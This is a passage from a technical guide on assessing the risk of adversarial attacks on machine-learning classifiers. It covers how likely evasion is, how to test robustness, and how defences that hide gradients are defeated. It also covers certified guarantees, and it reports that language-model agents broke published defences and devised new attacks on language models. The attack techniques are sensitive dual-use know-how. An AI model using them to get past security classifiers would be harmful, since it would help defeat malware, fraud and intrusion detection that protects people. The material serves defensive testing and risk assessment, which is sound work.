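"Impractical" means that the attack is possible, but getting the information it requires would cost the attacker an unreasonable amount. Raff and colleagues inferred the values in the table from each scenario and their own judgement, not from measurements. They apply the values to an average company, not to every company.

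They rate evasion as less likely when the attacker knows more, even though knowing the model makes evasion easier. They reason that someone who knows everything about a company's model and data is already powerful enough to do harm in easier ways. Such an attacker has often broken into the company's systems, so preventing break-ins should come first and making the model robust second. They also suggest that the difficulty of white-box attacks explains why nobody has observed them in the wild.

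Their review of eight well-known cases, taken mainly from the public catalogue MITRE ATLAS, supports this. They looked for attacks that happened outside academic research and were meant to do harm, and found that many supposedly real-world cases didn't qualify. The theft from the Chinese tax system is the only one of the eight in which criminals clearly took money. Some of the others depended on conditions that an attacker would struggle to arrange. To fool a system that identifies people by voice, for example, researchers apparently needed a room of known size and contents, with the speaker a set distance from the microphone.

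Evidence from practice supports the same conclusion. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and misuse, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. Apruzzese and colleagues found that the vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. When they examined a small subset of the rest, they found tricks that had been known for decades.

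*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), which studies how users perceive such pages, describes 100 examples from this work. Two researchers had tried to infer how each page fooled the detector, and they attributed 20 cases to cropping and eight to background patterns. One of the pages shown to users had a blurred logo, and a criminal can make any of these changes in an image editor.

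Attackers also have to defeat more than one model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The early layers block large-scale attacks, such as those that send many queries, and few messages reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system doesn't respond immediately, so spammers may not know which action led to their detection. The delay hinders black-box attackers most, because they learn from the system's responses. An attacker with a copy of the model can test attacks privately, but would need a copy of every layer that matters.

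A 2021 contest showed that an attacker's time matters. Contestants had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal who pays people by the hour might well prefer the third-place team's method.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about network intrusion detectors. It says that real attackers have no access to a deployed model's gradients, that outsiders can't normally query these detectors, and that the features of network traffic constrain one another. It argues that the most practical attacks are simple changes made blindly. The argument about access is weaker when the detector is a commercial product that an attacker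 can also buy.

### Where the sceptics make exceptions

Raff and colleagues accept that white-box attacks can matter for stolen models, models shipped to users and suppliers of successful models. They also consider the danger higher for governments, whose adversaries include other states with the resources to try many kinds of attack at once, and for banks and other financial firms, where the possible rewards continually attract attackers.

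Many mission-critical and business-critical classifiers fall under at least one of these exceptions. A carmaker or antivirus company that copied the "near zero" rating into its risk register would be ignoring the same paper's advice.

The probability can also be misleading because Raff and colleagues define it as the share of all predictions that are attacks, which can be tiny even when the number of attacks is not. If a bank handles ten million payments a year and ten of them are successful attacks worth €15,000 each, the share is one in a million, but the bank still loses up to €150,000. A carmaker might have one attack in billions of classifications, and that attack could kill somebody. An assessor should therefore convert this share into attacks per year before calling it negligible.

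The sceptics don't expect the likelihood to stay low either. Raff and colleagues warn that if a company improves only its ordinary security and its models' accuracy, an attack on the model will eventually become the easiest route left. Attackers would then have more reason to target the model, even though it is no weaker than before.

### What organisations say

The best-known survey, *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), is six years old. It covered 28 organisations, 18 of them with more than 1,000 employees. Ten worked in cybersecurity, five in health care and four in government, and most were based in the United States or Europe. At each organisation, the researchers interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person.

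Of 28 organisations asked whether they secured their machine-learning systems, three said yes, 22 said no, and three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer. Only five of the 28 said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. A security analyst at one organisation said its main threats were targeted phishing and malware, and that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

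The researchers also asked each organisation which single attack would affect it most. The published answers add up to 29, but there were only 28 organisations.

| Attack | Organisations that chose it |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Model stealing | 6 |
| Model inversion | 4 |
| Backdoored model | 4 |
| Finding out whose data trained the model | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | 2 |
| Adversarial examples in the physical world | 0 |

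The organisations were asked which attack would hurt most, not how many attacks they had suffered, so this table doesn't show that evasion is rare. Siva Kumar and colleagues also point out that the organisations had no physical products such as cars or drones. This may explain the zero in the last row, since a carmaker would probably have answered differently.

Later accounts describe the same lack of concern. Apruzzese and colleagues recall a 2022 seminar that opened with a large survey of practitioners by Kathrin Grosse and colleagues. When practitioners were asked about securing their machine-learning systems, a typical reply was "Why do so?" Some industry participants at the seminar said that "real attackers guess". *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites interviews with 72 participants, in which Boenisch and colleagues found low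 awareness of security and privacy threats because practitioners put functionality first.

Practitioners may be unconcerned because they know how their attackers behave, as a bank's fraud team probably does with most thieves, or because they have never investigated. Many of the security analysts Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed wrongly assumed that popular machine-learning toolkits were already secure against these attacks. The surveys are therefore better evidence of how organisations spend their money than of what attackers do.

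### Why a lack of reports is weak evidence

A successful evasion attack looks like an ordinary mistake. The classifier labels a malicious file as harmless, and nothing in its output shows whether someone caused the error deliberately. The public hears about an attack only if the victim notices the harm, traces it to the classifier, recognises that someone altered the input on purpose, and publishes the case.

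Suppose, again with invented figures, that 50 successful attacks happen every year. Victims trace one in ten to the classifier, recognise one in five of those as deliberate, and publish one in ten of the cases they recognise. The chance that a given attack becomes public is

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.2%

Over five years there would be 250 attacks, and the chance that none became public would be 0.998²⁵⁰, or about 61%, so the database would probably be empty. If victims managed each step half the time, about 31 of the 250 attacks would become public, and an empty database would be strong evidence that the attacks weren't happening. An assessor should therefore ask how many attacks anyone would have recognised before treating a lack of reports as reassuring.

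Whether anyone notices the harm from an attack depends on how the classifier is used. Investigators examine fatal car crashes closely, and customers complain when money disappears from their accounts, so people will usually notice the harm in these cases even if they misjudge its cause. But if a camera fails to record a getaway car, nobody complains, so the failure can go unnoticed.

Another gap in the phishing study is that it covered only pages the detector was uncertain about. A calculated attack can make a classifier give a wrong answer with high confidence, as Goodfellow and colleagues found with handwritten digits. A phisher with a copy of the detector would aim for a page that it confidently passes as harmless, and the study would have missed that page. The study is good evidence that simple tricks work, but much weaker evidence that nobody uses calculated attacks.

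Apruzzese and colleagues compare finding out whether an attacker used gradients to a *probatio diabolica*, a legal term for a proof that is practically impossible to give. They answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)", and they call for research on how to recognise adversarial examples after an attack.

Their slogan also covers less than it seems to, because an attacker with a full copy of a model, like Carminati and colleagues' simulated bank thief, may never compute a gradient. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers a similar attacker, who makes random changes and keeps whichever works best. If the attacker tests those changes on a stolen copy of the model, an investigator will find no sign of gradients.

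An owner can improve the evidence by keeping inputs that later turn out to be malicious, along with the score each one received and the version of the model that scored it. Investigators can then look for content whose only purpose is to change the score, such as the harmless strings that researchers added to malware to get it past Cylance.

### Whether AI makes these attacks cheaper

The sceptical case depends on how much effort attacks take, and AI may be reducing that effort. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) measured whether language models can break defences against adversarial examples without human help. The researchers narrowed more than 600,000 research papers down to 46 that proposed defences whose code they could get to run, which gave them 51 "real-world" implementations. They added 24 simpler implementations that serve as homework exercises in a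 self-study course.

The language model works as an agent, which means that it can write and run code and react to the results. It receives the defence's code, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, and has to return altered versions of the images. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half of what it was without an attack. The agent works in four steps:

1. Get the defended classifier to run on an image.
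2. Rewrite the classifier, if necessary, so that the agent can compute gradients through it.
3. Attack it with FGSM.
4. Extend this to PGD.

In the first version of the study, from March 2025, the best agent on real-world defences used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It completed the first step for 31 of 51 defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. Most failures therefore came before the attack itself, while the agent was dealing with messy research code. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow toolkit, because they kept calling functions that version didn't have.

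The version published in July 2025 gives higher scores.

| Attacker | Real-world defences broken | Homework-style defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 37% | 87% |

These models are now old, and language models have since become much better at writing code, which is where most of the attacks failed. The 37% is therefore better read as a minimum than as an estimate of what agents can do today.

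The attempts were also cheap. In the first version, an attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $0.51 per defence. At a success rate of 13%, that is about $4 for each real-world defence broken, not counting the work of building the agent. The most expensive model cost $3.74 per attempt, far less than a human expert would charge.

Agents can also help invent attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised new algorithms for white-box attacks on language models, and these algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

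The agents in *AutoAdvExBench* were given the code and a working model, so they didn't have to steal anything, and they only had to alter images, which is easier than altering malware without breaking it. Some of the defences already had published attacks that the models might have seen in training, though Carlini and colleagues found that even giving an agent the relevant attack paper didn't help much. A company can conclude from these results that an attacker who has its model will need less expertise than before, but not that anyone wants to attack it.

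An attacker's motive depends on whether the attack, now cheaper, is more profitable than the alternatives. In the malware example, if AI cuts the cost of the calculated attack from £20,000 to £2,000, it becomes more profitable than packing after six attempts instead of 57. Gangs with only a handful of targets would then have a reason to use it. How far the cost falls depends on which part of the work was expensive. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in a post quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues that the optimisation is cheap and the expensive part is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious common marks. Coding agents may reduce that engineering cost too, but *AutoAdvExBench* doesn't measure it.

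Other routes are also getting cheaper. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, reports that hackers are using systems of several AI agents to speed up intrusions. If AI also improved the packing tool enough to get past the scanner 80% of the time, the criminal would need 38 attempts before the £2,000 attack paid better. An assessor who updates the cost of attacking the model should therefore also update the cost of the other routes.

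### What an audit can rule out

An organisation can also look for attacks among its own decisions. Raff and colleagues recommend having people thoroughly check a random sample of them, which limits how common undetected attacks can be.

Suppose a bank audits 3,000 random decisions and finds no attack. If a share p of all decisions are attacks, the chance that a sample of 3,000 contains none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

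(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.1%

If the true share of attacks were higher than the bound, the audit would have included at least one attack more than 95% of the time. The bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of decisions audited.

A bound of 0.1% still allows about 1,000 attacks in a million decisions. If each were a €15,000 payment, the bank could lose €15 million, and that loss would still be consistent with its audit. To lower the bound to ten attacks in a million, the bank would have to check 300,000 decisions, which few organisations could afford.

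The bank can do better by sampling the payments where an attack would do the most harm. Suppose only 20,000 of the million payments are above €10,000. If the bank audits 3,000 of those and finds no attacks, the same bound of 0.1% means at most about 20 attacks among the large payments. This audit doesn't cover small payments, so the bank needs another way to limit losses from those.

The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every attack they see. If they recognise only one in five, the bound rises to 0.5%, or about 5,000 attacks in a million decisions. If they check only whether the paperwork looks normal, they may recognise none, and the audit gives no bound. The bank can measure the share they recognise by secretly adding simulated attacks to the sample and counting how many they find. It can test its other defences the same way, but testing the auditors matters most because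 the bank plans to treat their finding no attacks as evidence that attacks are rare.

An audit covers only the period it samples, so an audit of payments made in May will not reveal attacks by a thief who gets the model in June.

### From evidence to an estimate

An assessor can estimate a range for the probability of each step, assuming the earlier steps have happened, and multiply the ranges. This evidence doesn't justify a single precise figure. The figures below are an invented example for a bank that runs its own fraud detector on its own servers.

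| Step, within one year | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Someone willing to commit fraud gets a copy of the model | 1% | 10% |
| They use it for evasion and not for something easier | 10% | 50% |
| The attack gets money past the bank's checks | 50% | 90% |
| All three | 0.05% | 4.5% |

The high estimate is 90 times the low one, but the table still shows where better information would help most. The estimates for getting the model differ by a factor of ten, while those for the success of the attack differ by less than a factor of two. The bank would therefore learn more from checking who has read the model file than from another round of attack tests. If that check lowers the high estimate for getting the model from 10% to 2%, the high estimate for the whole chain falls from 4.5% to 0.9%.

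The assessor should write down the reason for each figure, so that others can challenge it and know when it is out of date. The assessor should also make a new estimate when a model leaks, when someone publishes an attack tool, or when security improves elsewhere. For example, if the bank makes telephone fraud much harder, some of the thieves who relied on it will look for another method, and they may offer money to an employee who has a copy of the fraud model.

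## Testing how often an attack succeeds

To estimate the likelihood of an attack, an assessor needs to know how often it would work for someone who has the model. Testers can measure this by attacking the system themselves. The system will look safer than it is if they use a weak attack, and more dangerous than it is if they allow changes that no attacker could make.

### Four stages of a test

Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to find malware in email attachments. Its testers can work in this order.

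1. State the harmful outcome, the changes the attacker can make and the number of attempts allowed. Here the outcome is that a malicious attachment reaches an employee's inbox and still runs. The attacker can add content to the file but can't remove the malicious code, and can send ten messages before the mail server blocks the sender.
2. Attack the bare model with full knowledge. The testers take the classifier out of the mail system and use its weights to calculate changes.
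3. Put the defences back and adapt the attack to each one. If the scanner strips unused content from a file before classifying it, the testers have to add their content somewhere that the scanner keeps.
4. Attack the whole system. The testers send the same files through a copy of the mail system, including its sender checks, its lists of trusted files and any human reviewers.

The first stage differs from one use to another because the harm, and the way an adversary would cause it, depend on the domain (*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, 2019). The stated outcome should be as specific as the harm. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used targeted attacks on ImageNet photographs because mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may not matter. In the hospital's test, an attack fails if it only makes the classifier confuse one malware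 family with another, because the scanner still blocks the file.

The limit on attempts should apply to the messages sent, not to the testers' computing time. Athalye and colleagues reject artificial limits on computing power, arguing that a defence is no more robust if an adversarial example takes ten seconds to calculate instead of one. An attacker who has the model can calculate in private for as long as they like, but every message they send gives the hospital a chance to notice the attack.

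Comparing the results of each stage shows where the protection comes from. Suppose testers alter 200 malicious files, and 180 get past the model alone, 110 get past the scanner after it strips unused content, and 30 reach an inbox. Much of the protection comes from the rest of the mail system, so the hospital should repeat the last stage whenever it changes its mail server, even if the classifier stays the same. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attack's impact may depend on weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure as well as in the model. For example, testing only Cylance's neural network would have missed the whitelist that researchers used to defeat the product.

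A buyer can ask a supplier to state its results in a form that others can check, because a claim like "resistant to adversarial attacks" is too vague to test. As an example of a testable claim, Athalye and colleagues give 90% accuracy when each pixel may change by up to 0.031 and the attacker has full white-box access.

### Why testers need the model even if attackers don't have it

An attacker who has the model can do everything a less informed attacker can, because they can ignore the extra knowledge. If no white-box attack works, no black-box attack will either. A white-box test of a secret model therefore gives a worst case for any attacker who makes the same kinds of changes. The result also remains valid if the model later leaks.

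A test only measures the attacks that the testers tried, so a model that survives one set of white-box attacks may still be vulnerable to weaker black-box ones. Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) write in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that models which withstand white-box attacks will necessarily resist weaker black-box ones, but this is true only of models that withstand every possible white-box attack. For example, one model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, had a robust accuracy of 71.28% under a standard set of attacks. Its robust accuracy fell to 64.20% when testers added adversarial examples made on an earlier model that it was based on. Testers with full access should therefore run black-box and transfer attacks too.

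A white-box result exaggerates the danger if an assessor applies it to people who don't have the model. Carminati and colleagues' simulated bank thief, for example, did much better with a copy of the detector than without one. An assessor should use a separate success rate for each level of access. Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone attacks with the model and a 20% chance that someone attacks without it, and that these attacks succeed 90% and 10% of the time. The chance of a successful attack is

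0.02 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 3.8%

Using the white-box rate for both would give 19.8%, about five times too high. The second rate should still be measured against a realistic attacker. Athalye and colleagues say a convincing test should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and query the model.

### Defences that only hide the gradient

Some defences stop the usual attack calculation from working without making the model any harder to fool. For example, the linear classifier from the first section had 100 features, and an attacker who could change each one by 0.1 lowered the score from 0.6 to −0.4. If the owner rounds every feature to the nearest 0.1 before computing the score, a very small change to a feature usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD, the many-step gradient attack, then has no direction to follow,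 and the testers report that it never succeeds. But changing a feature by the full 0.1 still moves its rounded value by 0.1, so an attacker who ignores the rounding when choosing directions still lowers the score to −0.4.

Athalye and colleagues checked for this problem in nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference accepted in 2018. All nine were claimed to withstand white-box attacks, but seven relied on hiding the gradient. The researchers completely defeated six of those seven and partly defeated the other. They describe three ways a defence can hide the gradient and give a remedy for each.

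Some defences include a step, such as rounding, that has no useful gradient. The tester runs the real step when computing the model's output but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. This technique is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If the step changes the input only slightly, the tester can often compute the gradient as though the step did nothing.

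The second is to make random changes to the input or the network, so that the gradient differs each time. The tester averages it over many random draws:

average gradient ≈ (1/n) × [∇L(t₁(x)) + … + ∇L(tₙ(x))]

Here L is the loss, and t₁ to tₙ are n random draws of the change the defence makes to the input x. For one defence that randomly switched off parts of the network, ten draws per step gave useful gradients.

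The third is to pass the input through so many rounds of computation that the gradient vanishes or becomes too large to use. The tester can rewrite the problem in terms of other variables that avoid the long computation, or use BPDA again.

The table shows the accuracy under attack that the designers of some of these defences reported, and the accuracy that remained after an adapted attack. Each pixel value could change by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

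| Defence | Accuracy reported | Accuracy under the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding of the image | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend, which uses a second network to clean up the image first | 46% | 9% |

The designers of the random resizing defence had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". The second row is the most worrying for a buyer. Adversarial training alone kept 47% accuracy, more than it did when combined with thermometer encoding. The designers of the combined defence had trained the network against too weak an attack, and it learned to resist only that one.

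Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a test has run into a hidden gradient:

- A one-step attack such as FGSM succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack with an unlimited perturbation budget doesn't reach 100% success.
- Random guesses within the budget find adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
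- A larger budget doesn't produce more successes.

Thermometer encoding with adversarial training showed the second sign. Its designers' white-box attack reduced accuracy to 80%, while adversarial examples transferred from another model reduced it to 67%. Comparing the two figures would have shown that the white-box attack was not working properly.

These signs are a reason to suspect that a defence hides its gradient, but their absence doesn't rule it out. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test. Some defences that add random noise hide the gradient without showing these signs.

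### Adapting the attack to each defence

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They also attacked 13 recent defences from leading conferences and got past every one. Most of these defences added no robustness. The designers of twelve accepted that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply.

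The earlier tests had often reused an attack designed against a different defence. Tramèr and colleagues instead first read each defence's paper and code to work out which part the defence depended on. Using existing techniques, they wrote the simplest attack that targeted that part, ran it, and used the result to improve the next attempt.

Much of the work was in choosing what the attack should maximise. In the hospital's case, an attack that only lowers the score for a file's correct malware family may just move the file into another malware family, so the attack should raise the score for "harmless" instead. Some defences add a detector that checks for unusual activity inside the network. To defeat one, a tester can pick an ordinary input from another category and alter the malicious input until an inner layer produces almost the same output for both, which leaves little unusual activity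 to detect.

The best attack may not use gradients even when the tester has them. One of the 13 defences, *k*-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can alter which outputs are kept, so the predictions change abruptly and the gradient is useless. On RobustBench, a model of this type had 18.50% robust accuracy under the standard attacks. Further runs, mostly of an attack that uses only the model's scores, reduced this to 7.40%. The leaderboard also cites an adaptive test that left a different *k*-winners model with 0.16% robust accuracy.

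Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated. RobustBench agrees that these attacks take a lot of time and can't be standardised, but says standard attacks give accurate estimates of robustness if its leaderboard restricts the types of model it accepts. The leaderboard's scores come from AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that need no manual tuning. This is a sensible way to compare hundreds of models, but a hospital with only one model to protect can have someone study that model individually.

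Automation has also improved since 2020. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a tool that screens models for hidden gradients before a full test, partly by comparing white-box and black-box results. The language-model agents in *AutoAdvExBench* broke some defences without human help. An agent's success proves that a defence is weak, but a person should still try to break any defence that the agent could not.

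*Position* (2025), a critique of research on attacks against language models, says that progress has been slow even on attacks that make small changes to images, often because tests weren't rigorous. It says the problem is worse for language models because they have no single well-defined task to secure. Assessors can avoid part of this problem when a language model used as a classifier has a fixed job, such as choosing "stop" or "proceed" for a robot, because they can define the wrong output exactly.

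### Feature values that no real file or flow could have

Researchers often alter only the list of numbers that a classifier receives, but an attacker may be unable to build a file or network traffic that produces those numbers.

A June 2026 paper by Raj and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. They trained three intrusion detectors, two neural networks and a random forest, on about a million network flows, each described by 30 features such as duration and packet lengths. They scaled each feature by its standard deviation, so an attack with a budget of 0.01 could change it by at most a hundredth of that deviation. They attacked the neural networks directly and tested the random forest on adversarial examples made for the first neural network.

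| Detector | Accuracy without an attack | FGSM, budget 0.01 | PGD, budget 0.01 | PGD, budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network (CNN) | 99.1% | 95.5% | 85.4% | 28.7% |
| Neural network (LSTM) | 99.4% | 85.0% | 68.6% | 29.6% |
| Random forest | 99.98% | 26.8% | 26.9% | 28.0% |

The CNN's 95.5% in the paper's summary comes from the one-step attack. PGD caused more than three times as many errors at the same budget. Raj and colleagues recommend this type of detector for production, but anyone who relied on the 95.5% figure would overestimate its robustness.

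The changes are also often impossible. Three of the features are the smallest, average and largest packet length, which are equal in a flow whose packets are all the same size. If the attack slightly raises the smallest and lowers the largest, it describes a flow whose smallest packet is bigger than its largest. Another feature is a code number for the network protocol, and a value a hundredth of the way from one code to the next doesn't correspond to any protocol.

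Raj and colleagues admit that their changes may not correspond to any real flow, though they call changes of this size plausible for an attacker. Later they write that their attacks "will still result in broken network packet samples". The table therefore shows how sensitive the detectors are to small input changes, but not how many intrusions could get past them.

Overall accuracy is also the wrong measure for this purpose, because an intruder wants the detector to label an attack harmless and gains little if the detector confuses one kind of attack with another. A detector that labelled every flow harmless would have scored 26.9% on this test, almost exactly what the random forest scored. The forest may have let nearly everything through, but confirming that would require knowing the share of attacks it labelled harmless.

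*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) sets a stricter standard by requiring the attacker to modify a real object. It describes two ways to search for such an attack. One uses the gradient to decide how the features should change, then looks for real modifications that move them in that direction. The other starts from modifications the attacker knows how to make and keeps those that help the attack, much as the simulated bank thief did.

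The same paper describes side effects, which are feature changes that the attacker doesn't want but can't avoid. Suppose that adding one block of harmless code to a malicious app changes 20 features, each of which moves the score by 0.01. If 14 changes lower the score and six raise it, the block lowers it by 0.08. An attacker who counted only the helpful changes would expect each block to lower the score by 0.14 and would plan to add five blocks to bring a score of 0.6 below zero, when the attack needs eight.

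Testers can avoid counting impossible attacks by building every altered file or network flow. They should run the file on an isolated machine to confirm that it still does its damage, or send the traffic across a test network, and then recompute the features from the result. Suppose 150 of 200 altered feature lists fool the classifier, but testers can build only 60 of them, and 15 of those 60 fail because of side effects. The success rate is then 45 out of 200, or 22.5%, instead of 75%.

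The opposite mistake is to assume that attackers can't build something because the testers couldn't. More skilled attackers may be able to build it unless a firm limit, such as a rule of the file format, prevents them.

### How robust the best image classifiers are

The most systematic measurements of robust accuracy come from RobustBench. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed all 186 defended models in RobustBench's four rankings. The table combines Bunzel's averages for ImageNet with RobustBench's best scores on two collections of smaller images. The budget is the most an attack may change each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255. The last column gives the share of initially correct answers that the attacks turned into errors.

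| Images and date | Budget | Models | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 April 2026 | 8 | Best defended model | 93.68% | 73.71% | 21% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 April 2026 | 8 | Undefended model | 94.78% | 0.0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, 3 April 2026 | 8 | Best defended model | 75.22% | 42.66% | 43% |
| ImageNet, July 2026 | 4 | Average of 30 defended models | 73.12% | 46.69% | 36% |

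Robust accuracy falls sharply from CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, to CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. The ImageNet row is an average, so the best model will have done better, but the attacks had only half the budget. These results suggest that a defended classifier for a complex task will still make many errors under a white-box attack that people can hardly see.

Progress in making classifiers robust has slowed too. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 now scores 44.04% on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, and the best model from 2020 scores 65.87%. The current leader, published in 2024, is less than eight points ahead of the 2020 model. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked the 2024 model first in June.

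Even recent papers can include a score that a better attack has lowered. Bunzel describes a different model, with a robust accuracy of 75.28%, as the most robust on CIFAR-10. That figure comes from the standard attacks, but an attack using BPDA lowers it to 73.10%, according to the leaderboard. Buyers should therefore ask for the lowest figure anyone has found.

These scores apply only to faint changes spread across an image. Athalye and colleagues warn that training on such changes gives only limited robustness to other kinds. A sticker, for example, changes a few pixels a lot and leaves the rest untouched. For this reason, *Auto-ART* tests each model under several kinds of limits on how an attacker can change the input. A carmaker should test with stickers, and a vendor of malware detectors should test with real files, regardless of the model's leaderboard rank.

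### What a certified guarantee covers

An attack can show that a model is weak but not that it is strong, because someone may later find a better attack. Certified methods instead offer a proof of strength. One of them, randomised smoothing, needs no knowledge of the classifier's inner workings.

1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to every value in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (sigma).
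2. Classify all the copies.
3. Return the category that the classifier chose most often.

A small change to the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the cloud stays where it was and the vote can't change much. The smallest shift that could change the winner depends on the size of its lead. If the classifier picks the leading category with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂, the output can't change within the radius

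R = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. For p₁ = 0.9 it is 1.28, and for p₂ = 0.1 it is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The radius is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If an attacker changes all of them equally, a radius of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1 allows a change of about 0.012 each, or about 3 steps out of 255. Covering every change within RobustBench's budget of 8 steps per value would take a radius of about 1.74. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so a radius of 0.64 allows less than half a step each. The guarantee is also weak against stickers, because changing a single value from 0 to 1 exceeds that radius.

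The owner also has to estimate the probabilities by sampling. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the same category, an owner who wants 99.9% confidence can claim a probability of only about 87%, and the radius falls to about 0.56. Even if all 1,000 got the same category, the radius would be only about 1.23. More copies would allow a larger radius, but the classifier would take longer to answer, which may be unacceptable in a car.

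The guarantee is that the output won't change within the radius, but that output may still be wrong. If the classifier already misses a tumour, it will keep missing it throughout the radius. The guarantee also doesn't cover the rest of the system, such as a whitelist that overrides the classifier. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes a "Shadow Attack" that Ghiasi and colleagues designed to defeat certified defences. Such an attack can succeed without contradicting the guarantee by making changes that are larger than the radius but that people still don't notice.

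Some other methods certify a whole budget directly. A 2020 model on the RobustBench leaderboard has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy under the standard attacks is 32.64%. Its true robust accuracy lies between the two, so the owner knows it almost exactly. But the model classifies only 44.73% of ordinary images correctly. The leading model's accuracy under attack is much higher, at 73.71%, but a better attack could lower it.

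Buyers should check that a "certified" figure rests on a proof. Raj and colleagues include a score called CLEVER among their certified measures, but they compute it as the average distance between inputs of the same category and acknowledge that it isn't a guarantee.

### From 200 attacks to an estimate

In the hospital's test, 30 of 200 altered files reached an inbox, a success rate of 15%. Another 200 files would probably give a slightly different number. The Wilson method gives a 95% interval for the true rate:

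[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.15, n = 200 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from about 11% to 21%. This assumes the testers chose the files at random from the kinds an attacker would use. If all 200 are variants of one piece of malware, they amount to far fewer than 200 separate tests.

An attacker who can send ten files needs only one to get through. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is

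1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 80%

At the two ends of the interval, it would be about 68% and 90%. A success rate that looks low for one file is therefore alarming if the attacker can keep trying.

The tries may not be independent, because the mail server might reject all ten messages from a sender it distrusts. If the ten files always succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one gets through stays at 15%. The testers can measure the actual chance by sending files in batches of ten, with a different sender for each batch, and counting the batches in which at least one file gets through.

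An attacker with a copy of the scanner can also do better than 15% per message by testing files on it before sending them. Of the testers' 200 files, 110 got past the scanner, and 30 of those reached an inbox. If the attacker discarded the 90 files the scanner caught, each file they sent would have a 27% chance of reaching an inbox, and ten independent tries would succeed at least once about 96% of the time. Someone who wants a car to miss a particular stop sign can't choose among 200 signs in this way, so the plain success rate is a better guide there.

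The interval covers only sampling error, and the error from missing a better attack can be much larger. A defence that combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack. On 10,000 test images, the 95% interval would be less than one percentage point either way, yet an attack adapted to the defence brought accuracy down to 30%. The hospital should record which attacks its testers tried, how long they spent and when they finished, and repeat the test when someone publishes an attack on a similar defence.

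## Scoring and ranking the risks

Few organisations can protect every classifier at once, so managers need to know which risks to deal with first. To rank the risks, an assessor combines estimates of how likely each attack is, how often it succeeds and how much harm it does. Some methods express the result as a score and others as an amount of money, and they can rank the same risks differently.

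### How FRAME calculates a score

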